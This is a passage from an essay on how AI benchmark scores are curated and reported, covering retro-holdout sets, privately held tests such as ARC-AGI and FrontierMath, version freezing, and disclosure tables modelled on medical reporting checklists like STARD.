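The method is also too coarse for most benchmarks. In the experiment, the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points even with 10,000 held-out examples, and leading models often differ by less than that. A benchmark with a few hundred items would need an even wider margin. Builders do better to limit how often they look at the results and to write new items from time to time.

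### Rebuilding a matching set

Even if the builder published every item, someone can still write a matching set later. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call such a set a retro-holdout. They made one for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, and compared models' scores on the old and new questions.

The comparison is fair only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones and otherwise similar. Haimes and colleagues required their set to pass four tests:

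- Models trained before TruthfulQA came out had to score about the same on both sets.
- A numerical measure of similarity in meaning had to show no significant difference between the sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance.
- People shown two old questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31% of the time, and guessing would give 33%.

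Some of the 20 newer models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. For GPT-4, the gap was 11 points. The gap reflects both contamination and any tuning to the public questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models in the difficulty test, the margin of error was 7 or 8 points either way, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Writing the questions was also slow because Haimes and colleagues did it without language models to avoid biasing the results.

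The adversarially filtered part of TruthfulQA could not be rebuilt because its builders had discarded questions that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. When a builder selects items by a model's failures, drawing another sample in the same way requires that model.

### Outside custody of the items

A developer can't drop or regrade items it never sees. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks and tests leading models itself on tasks it doesn't publish. It runs the tests to assess models, not to help improve them, so developers can't expect repeated rounds of feedback. Sponsors get no special access to the hidden tasks and can't delay results.

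The foundation calls these tasks "semi-private" because it has to send them to the developers' servers to run the models. It requires each developer to agree not to retain the data but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, models may be overfitting to the semi-private tasks.

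The retention rule has already caused a dispute. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 required the company to retain data, and that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model. The foundation offered to post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Because the foundation kept its tasks secure, the public had no verified score for a leading model.

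Another dispute was about the test settings. The Decoder reports that OpenAI got 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, by changing two settings in its API. This put it ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided the settings and cost are clearly reported. The foundation's policy is now to report results separately for a minimal, neutral set-up and for one that uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations.

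Developers can learn a benchmark's format even when its tasks are hidden. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, it was statistically tied with Fable 5 and another model. The ARC-AGI-3 score may overstate how well Opus 5 handles unfamiliar games, though these results don't show that Anthropic had seen the hidden tasks.

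FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a benchmark. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems, owns them, and received all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, says that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this, and that Epoch AI should have been more open with them. A developer with the solutions can check its own models' failures against them and report errors in the answer key, which its competitors can't do. I know of no evidence that OpenAI used its access this way.

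Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a partial check based on the problems that Epoch AI holds back. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems, it solved 25% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in the main set, so a gap there would have to be about 15 points to be significant. With so few held-back problems, the check can reveal large inflation but not an advantage of a few points.

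Technology may remove some of the conflict over access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect outside evaluators' test items poorly. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that tried to protect both sides. The model answered the test questions inside a secure area of a Google data centre that neither side could look into. According to OpenMined, which built the software, the evaluators (Singapore's AI Safety Institute and an organisation called AVERI) could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

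Such a set-up prevents the developer from reviewing only its model's failures. It probably also makes honest mistakes harder to find. If a wrong length limit causes every request to fail, for example, the developer's engineers can't read the responses to find out why.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret also prevents outsiders from reporting faults in them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and its major update came 19 months later.

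Having an outside organisation hold the test also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A developer with a veto could hold back an unfavourable score even if nobody had changed the test items. ARC Prize avoids this by committing to publish results within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public.

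### Freezing versions

When someone finds a fault, the fairest course is to leave the current benchmark version unchanged, correct the fault in the next version, and rescore every model on it. A developer who finds a wrong answer key in the week of a product launch can then report it, but can't use it to raise only one model's score. On CORE-Bench, this would have meant checking every agent's answers, not just Opus 4.5's.

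How much work rescoring takes depends on the fault, as two corrections to FrontierMath's Tier 4 in January 2026 show. In one case, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade saved answers from earlier runs. The correct answers came from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. In the other case, the problem statement was wrong, so the models had to attempt the corrected problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

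Each of the 48 private problems is worth 2.1 points, so the two corrections could change a score by more than 4 points. The 10% cut-off saved money and probably made little difference, because a model that solves fewer than five of the 48 would rarely solve this one. But the cut-off still depends on the score, and it gives only the stronger models a chance to gain.

Epoch AI handled the much larger June update differently. It corrected 135 problems, removed 12, released the result as version 2 and kept the version 1 results online. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. At first only a selection of notable models had new scores. Those for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models were still to come, so readers could not yet compare these models with the others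 on the corrected problems.

In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor suggests updating benchmarks the way software projects do, where anyone can report a bug and a minor release fixes only the known ones. Models then need to be rerun only on the changed tasks, so smaller updates take less work. The post gave a hypothetical Terminal-Bench 2.1 as an example, and that version now exists. For the comparison to be fair, the rerun has to include models that passed a changed task as well as those that failed it.

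Freezing a version treats the models equally, but it doesn't make the corrections unbiased. If the curator found them all by reading failures, the next version will still overstate scores. Freezing also leaves known errors in the current scores for weeks or months, which a public list of errors can partly make up for. Some older models will no longer be available to rerun on the new version, so their scores should stay with the old one. Placing them beside scores from the new version would make the newer models look more improved than they are.

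## What a published result should disclose

Blind review and sealed sets take time and money, which a developer may not have in the week before a launch. Describing what the curators did takes much less effort. Readers can then estimate how far off a score might be, as they could for GPT-5 because OpenAI had named the 23 missing tasks.

To judge a curated score, a reader needs to know:

- how many items the benchmark contains, and how many of them the evaluator ran, excluded and counted
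- which items the evaluator excluded, and why
- whether each exclusion rule came before or after the results
- which models' failures the reviewers inspected, and whether they could see the models' answers
- how many passes the reviewers checked, and how they chose them
- the score before and after each change

Nearly all of this fits in a small table. The one below continues the example of a model that passes 780 of 1,000 items, 20 of them wrongly, and fails 220, 40 of them wrongly. To show how to report exclusions, it assumes the benchmark originally had ten more items that were later removed.

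| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Items in the benchmark | 1,010 |
| Excluded before the run | 10 (item numbers in an appendix), because the reference solution failed in three clean runs; rule written before any model ran |
| Run and counted | 1,000 |
| Excluded after the run | None |
| Original score | 780/1,000 (78.0%) |
| Failures reviewed | All 220, for this model only; reviewers could see its answers |
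| Score after regrading 40 failures | 820/1,000 (82.0%) |
| Passes reviewed | 100 of 780, chosen at random; 2 were wrong |
| Estimated score after both reviews | 80.4%, with a standard error of 1.1 points |
| Other models | Not reviewed, so compare them with the 78.0% |

The developer could instead publish "82%, after correcting grading errors". That would be true, but readers would not know whether spurious passes had inflated the figure. Even a developer who had checked no passes could help by writing "none" in that row, so that readers know to treat the 82.0% as an upper limit.

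The ten exclusions matter little here. Depending on how the model would have done on them, its estimated score on all 1,010 items would be between 79.6% and 80.6%. The item numbers are still useful, because another developer may have left out ten different items. A reader who has both lists and each model's result on every item can rescore both models on the items both developers kept.

### Accounting for every patient

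The FDA recommends a similar account for studies of medical tests. Companies should report how many people they planned to test, tested, included in the final analysis and left out. They should also give each result as both a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%. Benchmark reports could do the same. If a benchmark of 500 tasks has been cut to 477, a reader who sees a score out of 477 is more likely to ask about the other 23 than one who sees only a percentage.

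The FDA suggests counting unclear results both ways as one option, though it says this may not suit every study. The same method would work for disputed benchmark items. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 30 of them disputed, and a model passes 770 of the other 970. Its score is 77.0% if the disputed items count as failures and 80.0% if they count as passes. Dropping them gives 79.4%, which looks precise but doesn't show that any items were disputed.

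Many medical journals use a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). One entry on it is a diagram of how participants moved through the study, showing how many the researchers excluded, why, and what results the rest received. A similar diagram for a benchmark would start with 1,010 items, branch off the ten exclusions, and end with the passes and failures before and after review.

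STARD-AI, a 40-item version for AI, followed in 2025. One study's completed form, *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, paraphrases the items. Researchers have to list their exclusion criteria for both people and data in the order they applied them. They also have to say how they handled missing and indeterminate results, and whether they stored the AI's outputs so that others can audit them. They have to report whether the people who decided each patient's true condition could see the AI's results. The equivalent for a benchmark is whether reviewers could see the model's answer when they corrected the answer key.

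In that paraphrase, STARD-AI doesn't directly cover whether an exclusion came after the results. It calls for researchers to separate planned from exploratory choices for cut-offs and some analyses, but not for exclusions. It also includes a registration number and a link to the study's protocol among the items to report, so a reader who looks up the protocol can compare the exclusions with the original plan.

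### Whether reporting rules change practice

The journal *Radiology* made the STARD checklist compulsory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved*, compared 39 diagnostic studies that it published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. Another journal, *European Radiology*, only encouraged authors to follow STARD, starting in 2017. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, had already compared 42 of its studies from 2015 with 72 from 2019. These are the shares of studies that reported five items relevant to curation:

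| | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| Whether those judging the true condition could see the new test's results | 26% | 37% | 21% | 26% |
| Table of test results against true condition | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |

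Flow diagrams became much more common in both journals, and increased more in the one that required them. This suggests that a requirement works better than a recommendation, although the journals differ in other ways and reporting may have been improving anyway. But *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that after STARD came out, adherence rose from 62% to 79% in studies of cardiac CT but stayed at about 72% in studies of SPECT, another type of heart scan. Good reporting was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions mentioned STARD.

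The second and third rows of the table, however, show that researchers did not get better at explaining how they handled indeterminate and missing results, where exclusions can do the most damage. The falls in *Radiology* could be due to chance, since they involve only a handful of studies. Some studies may also have had no indeterminate results to explain, but readers can't tell unless the researchers write "none".

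An editor can easily see that a paper lacks a flow diagram, but has to read closely to notice that the paper doesn't explain the awkward cases. This is a reason for benchmark papers to use a fixed table with a row for each disclosure, since a blank row is as easy to spot as a missing diagram.

### Checklists in machine learning

Machine learning has plenty of documentation advice, but little of it covers exclusions made after seeing results. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks. Poor documentation was a common complaint, and it is often hard to find out who made a benchmark's dataset, when and how. Eriksson and colleagues link this partly to the low status of dataset work and partly to the habit of reusing old datasets. In prominent computer-vision papers, more than 70% of the benchmark datasets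 came from other domains.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) proposes questions for dataset builders to answer, including whether they removed any items while cleaning the data. BetterBench, a Stanford checklist from 2024, lists 46 practices for designing, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. Both are mainly for builders, so they would apply to OpenAI when it filtered SWE-bench to make SWE-bench Verified, but not when it later scored a model without 23 of the tasks.

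REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, asks researchers which samples they excluded and why. But a researcher could answer honestly without mentioning that they chose the exclusions after reading a model's failures.

If researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they run it, readers can see that any exclusion missing from the plan was decided later. This only works if researchers register their plans, and just five of the 27 diagnostic studies from *Radiology* in 2019 gave a registration number. Preregistration is also less useful for AI developers, because a company that has run a benchmark on dozens of earlier versions of a model already knows which items the model tends to fail. Even if it writes its plan before the final run, it does so with some knowledge of the likely results.

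### Model reports from September 2026

Developers' own reports vary in how much they disclose, even within a single document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives its clearest account of an exclusion for Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of tasks that a law firm might give a junior lawyer. Anthropic left out 16 of the 1,251 tasks because of defective data, which it had identified before testing. Fable 5.1 fully completed 19.1% of the remaining 1,235, so its score on all 1,251 would be between 18.8% and 20.1%. Anthropic doesn't name the 16 tasks or describe the defects, but leaving them out can't have changed the score much.

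Exclusions matter more for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program itself scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. This rule doesn't depend on any model's answers, and anyone with the tests can apply it, so it is nearly as good as a list of the excluded tasks. But those tasks are 17% of the benchmark, so Fable 5.1's 87.6% on the rest could correspond to anything from 72.7% to 89.7% on the full set. Anthropic also doesn't say when it chose the 0.9 cut-off. A second score with a different cut-off would have shown whether the choice affected the result.

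Anthropic discloses less about its changes to CritPt, a set of 71 research problems in physics. It had experts rewrite 31 problems that were underspecified or ambiguous or had typos, and called the new version CritPT-Corrected. The new name helps readers avoid comparing its scores with ordinary CritPt scores. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the 31 problems, and its description includes no score on the original wording. If it found them by reading Claude's failures, the rewriting may have helped Claude more than other models.

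Anthropic read Fable 5.1's failed attempts at DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected. Although it reviewed only failures, it described the problem in a note and left the score at 67.4%, so the score remains comparable with other models' unreviewed scores. The note would be more useful with a count of the affected tasks.

Anthropic also looked for one type of spurious pass on Humanity's Last Exam: answers taken from web pages about the exam. Another Claude model searched every transcript from the runs in which Fable 5.1 had web access, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. It published the list of websites it had blocked, but not the number of answers it had regraded.

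OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* puts this kind of information in footnotes. One explains that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are missing from three life-science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. The reason is clear, but readers would learn more from the refusal rate and from scores calculated with and without the refused questions.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports two scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI let other Claude models take over when Fable 5.1 refused. The score was 85.0% with their help and 79.0% with every assisted attempt counted as a failure. Vals AI also reports that 23 of the 267 attempts were assisted, so readers can work out that 16 of those 23 passed.

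OpenAI published two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine: 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, but it kept all 20 in the count.

Sol's score on this test had changed during a confusing launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and was back at 87.8% in a later version of the post. These percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so the drop of almost ten points probably came from only four problems.

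Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI told Forlini that it was making fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Forlini's report doesn't show that OpenAI removed or regraded items, but outsiders had little to check the figures against. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card, the longer technical report, didn't include the number of test items for the hallucination benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, but wanted companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score.

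Both companies already keep such a record for their longer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. One entry in Anthropic's log corrects the effort level given for the model's best result on one benchmark. OpenAI's launch post has no such log, although many readers first see the scores there. Epoch AI goes further in its log for SWE-bench Verified, giving each change a version number and usually stating whether the change should affect existing scores.

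### Limits of disclosure

Disclosing a bias doesn't remove it. If the developer in the 1,000-item example had disclosed that it reviewed none of the passes, the 82.0% would still be 2 points too high. The range that readers can calculate may also be too wide to help. On ProgramBench, it spans 17 points, while Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by only 1.3.

Full disclosure can damage a private test. An item number reveals little by itself, but an explanation such as "the answer should be 12, not 15" reveals the answer. The evaluator can publish the number of excluded items and the general reasons, and give the full list only to an auditor or the organisation that holds the test. Before running the model, the evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code calculated from its contents. An auditor who later sees the list can use the code to confirm that it hasn't changed.

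The hardest problem to fix is that people copy scores without their footnotes. Anthropic and OpenAI both explained how they had scored models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Anthropic used a version with repaired tasks and grading scripts, reran two older models on it, and warned readers not to compare the results with earlier ones. OpenAI used official settings and a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's report and 70.2% in OpenAI's, where GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. Someone who copied these numbers into a new table without the notes could rank Astra above or below Opus 5, depending on which Opus 5 score they used.

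Others may leave out even a careful note when they copy a result. OpenAI's table repeats Fable 5.1's 67.4% on DeepSWE but omits Anthropic's warning about valid solutions that failed the tests.

Printing both scores together, as in "78.0% (80.4% after two-sided review)", would make the correction harder to overlook. The CORE-Bench leaderboard lists both of Opus 4.5's scores, although the announcement's title calls the benchmark solved.
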